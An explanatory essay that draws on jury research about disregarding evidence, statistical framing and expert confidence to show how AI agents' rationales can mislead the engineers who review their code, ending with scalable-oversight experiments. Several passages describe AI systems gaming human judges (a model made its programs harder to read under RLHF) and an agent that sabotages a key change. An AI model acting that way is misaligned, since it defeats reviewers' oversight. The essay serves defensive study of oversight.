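Kassin and Sommers (1997) tested whether a judge's reason for excluding evidence affects verdicts. College students read a summary of the trial of a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a neighbour. The case against him was weak apart from a recorded telephone call in which he incriminated himself. According to Wistrich and colleagues, 24% of the students convicted when they never learned of the call, and 79% convicted when the judge admitted it over an objection. When the judge excluded the call, 55% convicted if the reason was that the police had no warrant, and 24% if the reason was that the recording was too poor to make out.

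By the measure used for earlier experiments, the legal reason for disregarding the call removed 44% of its effect, and the practical reason removed all of it. This difference is hard to explain with the ironic process theory, because both groups had the same thing to suppress. The result is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the coherence account. However, the short summary of a weak case gave students little other evidence to reinterpret, and a yes-or-no verdict can hide leftover suspicion. The simplest explanation is that students stopped using the recording once they thought it was worthless.

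Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally "biased"*, go further and argue that people mostly use forbidden information because they want to. In one of their experiments, participants predicted how someone else would answer a multiple-choice question. They first said whether they would use the correct answer if they had it, and a random selection of them then received it. Knowing the answer distorted predictions only among those who had said they would use it. Participants were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge biases everyone equally.

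If the problem is motivation, a better argument should help even when the evidence is reliable. Dietvorst and Simonsohn repeated the murder trial with 571 participants and got the same difference between the two reasons. They then had the judge explain the consequences of allowing searches without warrants, and guilty votes fell. Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* (2019) reports that the more detailed the explanation, the more likely jurors were to ignore the call.

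Explanations have worked less well in other studies. Pickel found in 1995 that giving a legal explanation worked worse than giving none. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, tested several instructions to disregard a wiretap in which an employee admitted taking $5,200 from a safe. Participants listened to about five minutes of evidence, deliberately balanced between guilt and innocence. The percentages below are converted from the published odds.

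| What participants heard | Convicted | Share of the wiretap's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% | |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% | none |
| Plain instruction to disregard | 82% | about 30% |
| Explanation that the wiretap violated constitutional rights | 83% | about 30% |
| Warning that disregarding is difficult, with a request to make an effort | 75% | about 50% |
| Bonus for matching the majority of people who never heard the wiretap | 75% | about 50% |

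All four instructions reduced convictions, but none brought them down to 56%. The constitutional explanation did no better than the plain instruction. Asking for effort may have worked better, but each group had fewer than a hundred people, so the seven-point gap could be due to chance. Engel and colleagues also recruited the groups in separate waves, which makes the comparison with people who never heard the wiretap less reliable than in a single randomised experiment.

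The 75% conviction rate doesn't show that people tried to ignore the wiretap and failed, even though a 50-cent bonus paid them to set it aside. Among those who never heard the wiretap, 56% had convicted, so the majority verdict was guilty. A participant who guessed this correctly would have convicted to earn the bonus.

Instructions to disregard evidence have worked best when the reason given is that the evidence is unreliable. Courts often can't give that reason, but an organisation that wants accurate reviews usually can.

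### Making people suspicious

Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997) gave some mock jurors a reason to question why incriminating material had been presented. In one study, participants read incriminating newspaper coverage, and some also read an article in which the defence lawyer questioned the press's motives for printing it. In the other, the defence lawyer objected to inadmissible testimony and, for some participants, also questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing it. Sandberg and colleagues report that suspicion brought verdicts close to those of jurors who had never seen the material. Wistrich and colleagues report that the material influenced people whether or not they had been told to disregard it.

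Suspicion may work because it gives people a reason to discount evidence without ordering them to, so they have less to rebel against. But it can also mislead them, as when a juror discounts a true confession because the prosecutor presenting it has shabby motives. Courts also limit who can use the technique, since a lawyer may question the other side's motives but a judge has to appear impartial.

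### Talking it over

Juries discuss a case before deciding, so experiments on lone jurors may exaggerate the problem. In *The effect of jury deliberations on jurors' propensity to disregard inadmissible evidence*, London and Nunez (2000) ran two experiments in which inadmissible evidence biased mock jurors before they deliberated, and deliberation then reduced the bias. In the first, jurors who had deliberated disregarded incriminating evidence that the judge had excluded to protect the defendant's right to a fair process, a kind of legal reason that had only partly worked on students deciding alone. The second experiment had the same result with evidence that was less incriminating, and jurors misjudged how much that evidence had influenced their verdicts.

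Kerwin and Shaffer's juries also followed an instruction better than individuals did, but other studies did not find this benefit. Hans and Doob found in 1975 that deliberation increased the effect of inadmissible evidence. For a thesis at American University, Schaffer (1984) showed an edited recording of a real civil trial to 420 adults in panels of six. Panels failed to disregard inadmissible evidence when the judge only upheld an objection to it, but succeeded when the judge added an explanation. Deliberation had no consistent effect on the verdicts of panels or of their individual members.

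Discussion probably helps when a juror remembers the instruction and is willing to enforce it. But if most jurors have already settled on a story that includes the evidence they were told to disregard, discussion gives them a chance to convince the rest. The studies are too few and too different in design to show which happens more often.

### Four remedies at once

Sandberg and colleagues tried to build the best package from remedies that lawyers and judges could use. Their mock jurors read about a man charged with second-degree murder after a shooting in a bar, who claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old criminal conviction. Everyone in the first study received the judge's usual instruction to disregard it, and the researchers independently added or left out each of these:

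- **Suspicion:** the defence lawyer asked why the prosecution would bring up an old conviction, and suggested it was because the case was so weak.
- **A substantive reason:** the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- **Commitment:** jurors promised at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
- **Advice:** jurors suggested how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

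That makes 16 combinations, with about twenty of the 322 participants in each. Of the single additions and their combinations, only all four together had a significant effect (p = 0.03). Sandberg and colleagues report that the modelled chance of a not-guilty vote rose from 48.2% with no additions to 60.0% with all four.

The first of those figures seems to be a misreading of their analysis. They scored each remedy +1 when present and −1 when absent, and scored the combination by multiplying the four numbers. The product is +1 when all four remedies are present, but also when none is or when exactly two are. The significant result therefore compares people who received an even number of remedies with people who received an odd number, a difference that no theory behind the package predicts. Under this scoring, 48.2% is roughly the average for all 16 groups. Adding up the published coefficients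 gives about 54% for the group with no remedies, so the full package was ahead by only about six points, with some twenty people in each group.

A significant result could also have arisen by chance, because the analysis tested 15 separate effects without adjusting for their number. If none of them were real, the probability of at least one p-value falling below the usual threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

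The second study is better evidence, because it compared the full package directly with three alternatives among 624 new participants. The conviction rates were:

- 43.5% among people who never learned of the old conviction
- 44.7% among those who learned of it without any objection
- 46.5% among those who received the usual instruction to disregard it
- 37.2% among those who received the instruction and all four remedies

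The differences among the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.371). The package beat the plain instruction only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. Sandberg and colleagues had predicted the direction in advance, so the choice is defensible, but a two-tailed test gives p = 0.098. They report the benefit as an odds ratio of 1.47 and describe people given only the instruction as 1.47 times more likely to convict, but that group's conviction rate was only 1.25 times the package group's.

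Even if the package lowered convictions, the study can't show that it helped jurors disregard the old conviction, because learning of that conviction had raised the conviction rate by only 1.2 points (p = 0.823). Jurors who disregarded it perfectly would have convicted about 43.5% of the time. The package group's rate was six points lower than that, but the gap is within the range of chance, so it doesn't establish that they overcorrected either. If the drop is real, general sympathy for the defence would explain it at least as well. One part of the package was a defence lawyer telling jurors that the prosecution's case was weak, which is a reason to acquit whether or not they know about an old conviction.

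The choice of evidence was unlucky, and Engel and colleagues had the same problem at first. They expected a criminal past to bias participants and tried five versions, from a co-worker's suspicions to a police officer's account of a theft at the same workplace. None significantly raised convictions. They had a bias to remedy only after they switched to the wiretap. A fair test of the four-part package would need evidence as strong as the wiretap, and should also give the lawyer's speech about a weak case to some jurors who never hear the forbidden evidence.

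Other features of the Sandberg trials may have hidden real differences. Participants in the second study spent about eight minutes on average, and the only attention checks were minimum times on each page. One participant reported having a reasonable doubt but convicting because the victim was dead. Sandberg and colleagues say the results show early promise but the package isn't ready for wholesale legal reform.

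### Telling a reviewer to ignore a rationale

None of these experiments involved AI-generated material, so applying them to reviewers requires inference. Simply telling the engineer to "ignore the agent's rationale" looks like the weakest option, because the engineer must suppress a thought, possibly at the end of a long shift, without being given a reason. Wistrich and colleagues cite research suggesting that concentrating on wanted thoughts works better than suppressing unwanted ones. It would be more promising to give the engineer another task, such as writing down what each deleted line did.

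A substantive reason to disregard the material should help more, if it is true and specific. For example, an engineer who reads "This agent describes half of its faulty changes as safe to merge" can see how little to trust the agent's description, but the organisation has to measure that figure first.

Suspicion is easy to justify, since developers often train agents in ways that reward approval. Its drawback is easy to miss in the jury studies because researchers tend to count a lower conviction rate as a success, whereas a reviewer who rejects sound code has made an error. If an agent makes 90 sound changes and 10 faulty ones, and suspicion makes the engineer reject an additional 10% of the sound ones, the engineer needlessly rejects nine changes when there were only ten faulty ones to catch. That may still be worthwhile for login code, where one mistake could be very harmful, but probably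 not for the wording of a help page.

Asking reviewers to commit in advance, or to advise future reviewers, takes almost no effort. But neither has shown an effect on jurors by itself, and a promise made on Monday may have little influence by the two-hundredth change on Thursday. Discussion with a colleague has more support, but it takes more time, and two engineers who have read the same rationale may share a misreading. It would make more sense for the colleague to review the code without having read the rationale, an option no jury in these experiments had.

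The problem described by the coherence account is the hardest to fix with an instruction given after the engineer has read the rationale. Once the engineer sees the deletion of the password limit as tidying up, they can sincerely exclude the rationale from their reasons and still approve the change. Asking whether the rationale influenced them is unlikely to reveal this, because London and Nunez's jurors could not accurately judge such influence.

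## How does an expert's way of presenting evidence change the verdict?

Telling reviewers to disregard material makes sense only if it deserves no weight, and most of what they read deserves some. The engineer should consider the 212 passing tests, but how much weight they get may depend on how the agent describes them. Courtroom experiments can isolate this effect because researchers can keep the facts of a case fixed, change a sentence, and see whether the verdict changes.

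### One DNA match, two descriptions

In the 1990s Jonathan Koehler, a decision researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, ran experiments in which experts presented DNA evidence to mock jurors. One group heard the defendant's chance of matching by coincidence as a percentage, such as 0.1%, while the other heard how many people would match by coincidence, such as 1 in 1,000. The two figures are equal, and only one sentence of the case differed, according to Newswise's *Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998). Times Higher Education reported that 56% of the first group thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source of the DNA, compared with 10% of the second. Many jurors in the second group put the chance below 1%.

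Both descriptions were true, and nobody can say which group came closer to the right answer without knowing the rest of the case. But the choice of wording is not evidence of whose blood it was, so the gap of 46 percentage points means that at least one group gave the match too much or too little weight.

An expert can give a DNA match statistic as a percentage about the suspect or as a count of other people who would match. Koehler and Macchi (2004), in *Thinking about Low-Probability Events*, proposed that a coincidence seems more plausible when people can easily imagine someone it would happen to. They gave mock jurors the same match rate as 0.1 out of 100, 1 out of 1,000 or 2 out of 2,000, among other versions. Jurors can picture two other people who match more easily than a tenth of a person. They gave more weight to the defendant's claim of coincidence when the statistic made other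 matching people easy to imagine.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

Suppose one person in a million has a certain DNA profile, and police find that profile in blood at a crime scene in a city of two million. The expected number of residents who match by chance is

2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.

So about two people in the city match, besides whoever left the blood. If the culprit certainly lives there and only the DNA points to the defendant, he is one of about three matching people, and the chance that he left the blood is about one in three.

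A prosecutor might argue instead that an innocent person would match only one time in a million, so there is only one chance in a million that this defendant is innocent. This is the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance of a match if someone is innocent with the chance that someone is innocent if they match. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, compare it to reasoning that because 99% of Peruvians speak Spanish, 99% of Spanish speakers must be Peruvian. (Even a man who did leave the blood may have had an innocent reason to be there, which is a further gap in the argument.)

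The correct calculation starts from how likely the defendant was to be the source before the test:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if he is the source ÷ chance of a match if he is not).

With a reliable test and a one-in-a-million profile, the match multiplies the odds by a million. Where that leaves them depends on the other evidence. In this table, the defendant was no more likely than any of the other possible sources before the test:

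| Other people who could have left the blood | Expected to match by chance | Chance that the defendant left it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 2 | about 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | about 99.9% |

The match narrows the possible sources from two million people to about three, including the defendant. A witness who saw him near the scene would now matter a great deal. Defence lawyers therefore commit a fallacy of their own when they argue that the match is worthless because two other people in the city would match too.

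The wording of a statistic affects which of the two fallacies people are more likely to commit. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave undergraduates written evidence about a suspect who shared some characteristic with the criminal. Students made more errors favouring the prosecution when the frequency of the characteristic was given as a conditional probability, meaning the chance that someone would match if innocent, and more errors favouring the defence when it was given as a percentage. In a second experiment, students read both fallacious arguments, and most failed to see what was wrong with at least one. This is worrying for anyone reading an AI-generated rationale, because readers may accept a fallacy written by someone else that they would never have come up with themselves.

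Experts make the same mistake. In *McDaniel v. Brown*, a DNA analyst equated the probability of a random match with the probability that someone else was the source. A case study from the National Academies describes this as the only case in which the US Supreme Court has examined the substance of DNA testimony. The Court identified that error and an underestimate of the chance that one of the defendant's brothers would match, but held that the jury still had enough evidence to convict.

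### Are jurors overwhelmed by numbers?

Kaye and colleagues tested the common fear that an impressive number will override all doubt, using a more realistic setup than most studies. They recruited 480 people who had answered a summons for jury duty in Delaware, showed them a 70-minute film of a robbery trial, and had them deliberate in 60 juries of eight. In the film, the robber had dropped a sweatshirt containing two hairs whose mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. This type of DNA is inherited from the mother and is less distinctive than ordinary DNA.

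A prosecution expert testified that the test would exclude 99.98% of white men, then agreed under cross-examination that this left six in the area who could have been the source. A defence expert, who also counted near matches, put the number at 57. Most jurors accepted the defence's criticism of the calculation. Some committed the prosecutor's fallacy, but more were inclined to agree with the opposite fallacy, that a match shared by dozens of men was worthless.

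The experiment didn't present the two fallacies equally. The researchers kept the prosecutor and the prosecution's expert from suggesting the prosecutor's fallacy, as courts require, while the defence lawyer openly argued the defence attorney's fallacy. The jurors may have been following the only bad argument they heard. Still, the experiment shows that a figure like 99.98% can lose much of its force when someone converts it into a number of people.

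Kaye and colleagues list several earlier experiments with similar results, in which people gave a DNA match less weight than the formula above would justify. Many of those studies used students, short written summaries and no deliberation, so the size of the shortfall in a real trial is uncertain. Still, it would be a mistake to make statistics sound less impressive if people already tend to undervalue them. The aim should be to give the number that is relevant to the decision, in a form people can use.

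Often the most impressive number is irrelevant to the decision. In a 1995 experiment by Koehler and colleagues, the chance of a coincidental match was one in a billion, but the laboratory made errors at a rate of 2 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If those errors include false reports of a match, the chance of a false match at the higher rate is about 2 in 100, and the one-in-a-billion chance of coincidence adds almost nothing to it. Kaye and colleagues report that mock jurors who received only the one-in-a-billion figure convicted twice as often as those who received the more informative error rates.

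Lindsey and colleagues (2003), in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, found that people gave more correct answers when they saw the evidence as counts of true and false matches rather than as probabilities. In their case, one person in a million had the profile, and the test falsely reported a match for one in 100,000 people who did not. Testing everyone in the city of two million would turn up the source of the DNA, about two other people who share the profile, and about twenty false reports. With no other evidence, a man with a reported match would be one of 23 and so have about a 4% chance of being the source.

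### When the wording of a forensic conclusion matters

Examiners who compare hairs, bite marks or fingerprints have traditionally described a match in words, whereas DNA analysts can attach a number to it. Courts have argued over which words to allow. McQuiston-Surrett and Saks (2009), in *The Testimony of Forensic Identification Science*, varied how an examiner described a match between hairs. Qualitative wording, such as calling the hairs a match, hurt the defendant more than giving the frequency of such hairs. Telling people about the limits of hair comparison did little to change their judgements.

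Garrett and Mitchell (2013) got a different result for fingerprints in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*. In two studies they varied how an examiner described a match, from a bare statement to a detailed claim of near certainty. The wording had little effect on whether people thought the suspect was guilty. People gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that a mistake was possible, and it made no difference whether the admission came in the examiner's own account or under cross-examination.

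Phrasing most likely had a weak effect because people already had views about fingerprints. Garrett and Mitchell's participants overwhelmingly believed that fingerprints are unique and that examiners identify them reliably, so stronger wording could add little. Few people have firm views about hair comparison, so the examiner's choice of words can influence them more. If this is right, the effect of confident wording on a reviewer will depend on how reliable the reviewer already thinks the AI system is. For example, an engineer who trusts the agent completely may respond in much the same way to "fixed" and "almost certainly fixed".

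In the fingerprint studies, admitting the possibility of error had less effect when the examiner also described the method of comparison. The description presumably made the work sound careful, although describing a procedure doesn't show how often it fails. This should worry anyone who relies on disclaimers, because a reviewer may likewise give less weight to the warning when an agent writes "I checked every call site and ran a security review; mistakes remain possible".

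### Judging the speaker instead of the argument

Jurors have to decide whether to believe a scientist's testimony even when they can't follow the reasoning. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped civil trial about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused a plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied the expert's credentials and whether the testimony was simple or highly technical. Strong credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly technical. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on what the expert said.

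Psychologists explain this by distinguishing two ways of being persuaded. People who are able and willing to examine an argument respond mostly to its quality. When they lack the knowledge, time or interest, they rely on cues such as the speaker's status, confidence or fluency. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) showed the effect of interest. Students heard a case for making seniors pass a comprehensive exam. Those who expected the rule to affect them responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while those who expected it long after they had graduated responded more to the source's expertise.

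Many reviewers meet both conditions for falling back on cues. The engineer reviewing the login code did not write it and has twenty other changes waiting. Relying on cues can be reasonable, since a toxicologist with strong credentials is probably right about PCBs more often than one without them, and a juror has no time to learn toxicology.

Credentials, however, are less useful to a reviewer than to a juror, because they help people choose between sources, such as two experts who disagree. The engineer has to tell one agent's sound changes from its faulty ones, and the agent's reputation is the same for both. An excellent record should raise the engineer's initial confidence in all the agent's changes, but it can't help pick out the bad one. Complexity makes this worse, because an engineer who can't read a change has little except the agent's record to go on. The small programming model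 that learned to write less readable programs under RLHF was, in effect, shifting its judges away from evaluating the argument and towards relying on cues.

Technical vocabulary can also make a bad explanation seem better, even when the speaker has no credentials. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with logically irrelevant remarks about the brain added. Members of the public and students in a neuroscience course found explanations with these remarks more satisfying, especially when the explanation was bad. Neuroscience experts were not taken in. Because the students were affected too, a little training may not be enough to protect a reviewer.

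### How courts screen experts

In American federal courts, a judge rather than the jury decides whether an expert may testify, under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and the testimony must be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case.

The rule already contained most of these requirements before 2023, but many courts had left them for the jury to weigh. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the rule's drafters therefore amended it to state the standard of proof. The side offering the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. In their note to the amendment, the drafters give a reason close to Cooper's finding: jurors may lack the knowledge to tell when an expert's conclusion goes further than the method can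 support. They also tell forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective and could be wrong.

That advice about certainty may do less than its drafters hope, because changing the phrase had little effect on jurors in the fingerprint studies. Making examiners admit that errors happen should help more, and an actual error rate would give jurors a number to calculate with.

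Rule 702 applies to a human expert who relies on AI. It does not clearly apply when someone with no expertise presents the output, such as a technician who only operated a facial recognition system. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

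A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding such output to the same standards as an expert's opinion. The committee that drafts evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The comments were mixed. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought there was not yet a problem that needed a rule.

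In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and kept working on a narrower draft. According to Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, the new draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect.

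Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026 and opened with a panel on faked recordings. Bellin writes that the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period", which is true of the published text but not of the redraft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. No version of Rule 707 was in force as of autumn 2026.

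Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. The extended rule would also cover what an AI system told them, with exceptions for output that deserves to be admitted. The committee thought the existing hearsay rule was a poor fit because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

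The draft note to Rule 707 says that this inability to cross-examine remains a concern even for output that passes the test. It suggests that judges tell jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and not to assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. Judging by the experiments on instructions to disregard, a specific reason for doubt, such as that system's error rate on similar cases, would probably be more effective than this general warning.

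### Software in the witness box

Courts already use a good deal of software whose workings jurors can't inspect, including programs that match faces from video, locate gunshots, and interpret DNA samples that mix material from several people. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in the US public defence community, including defenders and the specialists who help them. The interviews showed how hard this evidence is to challenge. One difficulty interviewees described was that judges and jurors viewed the software uncritically.

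The DNA programs calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the sample is if the defendant contributed to it with how probable it is if only other people did. But an analyst first has to tell the program how many people's DNA is in the mixture and which two explanations to compare. An uncritical listener who hears only the final ratio may take it for a measurement, although it depends partly on the analyst's judgement.

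Defenders relied heavily on outside experts to find flaws and explain them in court, but these experts were scarce and defence offices had little money to pay them. Several interviewees also said that when a judge let them examine a program closely, prosecutors and software companies sometimes withdrew the evidence. If this happens often, few courts will rule on a program's weaknesses, and later juries will have no such rulings to hear about.

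These accounts come from advocates whose job is to contest the software. They are good evidence about the obstacles defenders face, but Jin and Salehi did not measure how much jurors trusted a program or whether that trust was misplaced. An overworked defender might also blame jurors for a loss even though the software was right.

### The same cues in AI prose

AI systems can easily add a human expert's cues to every answer, and the best-studied of these cues is stated confidence. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from what looked like an AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect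 that could have been due to chance. First-person doubt reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested confidence and length together in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. With the model's normal explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that the certainty they expressed matched the model's internal probabilities. Participants' estimates became more accurate overall, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

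So stated confidence can help a reviewer only if it varies with the chance of being right. Like the coding agent's "safe to merge", "I am certain" is useless if a model writes it as often on wrong answers as on correct ones.

Ordinary training may push models towards sounding confident whether or not they are right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) found that chatbots rarely volunteered doubt, even when they were wrong. When they were asked to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the answers they marked as confident were wrong. The researchers also found that, in the kind of preference data that developers use for RLHF, raters were biased against text expressing uncertainty. Newer models may be better calibrated, but training on such preferences still rewards a confident tone.

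A confident system can also change how sure reviewers are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues found in a randomised experiment that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI system displayed, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. Telling people straight away whether each decision was right weakened the effect. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found that confident human witnesses lost more credibility after an error than hesitant ones did. Confidence is risky for a speaker only when listeners find out about the errors. A reviewer who approves the login change on Tuesday may never learn that it allowed an attack in March, so seeded cases may be the only source of feedback.

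No comparable series of experiments has tested how the choice of statistic in an AI's rationale affects reviewers, but the DNA studies suggest what to look for. If an agent's new login code works 99.9% of the time and customers log in 500,000 times a day, the agent could truthfully report either the success rate or the 500 logins that will fail each day. The success rate makes the job sound finished, while the number of failures makes the engineer think of 500 annoyed customers.

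The prosecutor's fallacy can mislead an auditor too. Suppose a filter catches every harmful action an agent takes and wrongly flags only one harmless action in 1,000. An auditor might conclude that a flagged action is 99.9% likely to be harmful. But if the agent takes 200,000 actions and five are harmful, the filter flags those five and about 200 harmless ones, so a flagged action has only about a 2% chance of being harmful. Ignoring the flag would be just as wrong, because it raises that chance about a thousandfold.

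An agent's report that "All 212 tests pass" resembles the one-in-a-billion figure given without the laboratory's error rate. It is accurate and sounds decisive, but the engineer needs to know how often this agent's changes turn out faulty after passing every test. The agent may not have that number, but the organisation can estimate it from past changes. It could print the estimate beside the agent's claim as a count, such as "6 of the last 100 changes that passed all tests had to be reversed".

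## How far does AI-written material mislead the people who check it?

The courtroom experiments used human witnesses and lawyers. In later experiments, an AI system supplied the argument. These experiments cover three different situations, so their results aren't all evidence of the same problem. In the first, the system answers as well as it can but may still be wrong, and the reviewer's mistake is to trust it. In the second, developers have trained or prompted the system to be convincing, which can make its wrong answers harder to spot. In the third, someone has told the system to push people towards a bad choice.

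Which safeguards will work depends on whether the AI makes honest mistakes or misleads reviewers deliberately. An engineer who knows that an honest coding agent gets one change in ten wrong knows roughly how far to trust it. That error rate is of little use with an agent that behaves well until it sabotages an important change.

### Trusting an honest system that is wrong

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online and gave each person four hard questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that very few people know. Participants first gave their best guess as a probability, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, and gave a final probability. They spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had asked the model every question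 beforehand and made sure it was right on exactly three of each person's four. They told participants only that the model was right most of the time.

Before the conversation, participants were right 55% of the time, which is close to chance, and gave the model's answer a 53% chance of being correct. Afterwards they gave it 81%. Someone who knew only the model's record, and nothing about the subject, should have said 75%, so on average participants trusted the model only slightly too much. They mainly struggled to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

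To measure this, Recchia and colleagues converted each probability *p* into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of about 1, and 88% about 2. The scale stretches out near certainty, so moving from 98% to 99%, which halves the chance of being wrong, counts for much more than moving from 50% to 51%. Participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 when it was right, and still moved towards it by 0.80 when it was wrong. For someone who started at 50%, the first shift leads to 82% and the second to 69%.

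Participants' final accuracy was 71%, so they would have done better to accept everything the model said. The table shows why by separating the questions the model got wrong from those it got right. Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong. The figures for the other 576 are calculated from their overall accuracy.

| | Participant ended up right | Participant ended up wrong or undecided |
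|---|---|---|
| Model right (576 questions) | about 473 | about 103 |
| Model wrong (192 questions) | 72 | 120 |

The over-reliance rate was therefore about 63%. Participants avoided 72 of the model's errors, but they also failed to accept about 103 of its correct answers. Some of the 72 successes did not result from careful checking. In 20, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or did both.

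Half the participants also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each answer. This was meant to reduce confirmation bias by making people consider that the other answer might be right. These participants moved less towards the model's answer (1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others). Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but chance could easily explain that gap. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong, a difference that chance could not easily explain (p < 0.001), although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

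Reading both arguments also made participants' probabilities less accurate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other participants (lower is better). This is probably because the others confidently backed a model that was usually right. Their confidence would have worsened their scores more if the model had been wrong more often.

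Some participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but this made no detectable difference. It was a poor test of whether money helps, because the bonus depended on whether another AI system could improve by imitating their questioning, not on whether their own answers were right.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

These participants had little time and could not look anything up. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had already done well on a small version of the task, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions on the web. In one Lojban question, the two proposed translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral differed by a single word. Participants gave a probability before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after doing their research. GPT-4 answered three quarters of the questions correctly.

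Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

Half the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. It made people move less towards GPT-4's right answers, but no less towards its wrong ones. One reason may be that many of the suggestions were poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The study had a good chance of detecting a gain of four questions out of 48, but it could have missed a smaller one.

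Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias: people who expected the AI to be right took any support for its claims as support for its conclusion. That is plausible, but another explanation is that a wrong answer can rest on many true statements, which hold up when someone checks them. The engineer reviewing the login change could confirm that the agent had found the root cause and that all 212 tests passed, and reasonably feel surer of the change, but still have no reason to think about the password limit.

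Separating these explanations would require a large group who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. The study had only ten such people. They averaged 73% accuracy, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. The top two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and the bottom two scored 50% and 58%. Scores among those who had seen the answers clustered closely around 74%. This would be expected if most of them usually accepted GPT-4's answers, since anyone who always accepted them would score exactly 75%.

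Recchia and colleagues also point out that a reviewer can be biased without reading any argument, just by knowing or guessing the system's answer. This is hard to avoid when an engineer reviews a code change proposed by an AI agent, because the proposal itself implies that the change is sound.

### Why an earlier study looked more hopeful

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker reviewers judge the work of more capable AI systems. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an encouraging result from one of the first experiments on it. People answered multiple-choice questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from school, university and professional exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to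 consult.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People using the chatbot | 75% | 77% |

In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people using a chatbot answered questions more accurately than people without it or the chatbot alone, but the results come from four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group for doing too well without help, since the experiment was about people who know less than the system. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which real reviewers would rarely see. The chatbot raised participants' confidence as well as their accuracy, and participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible.

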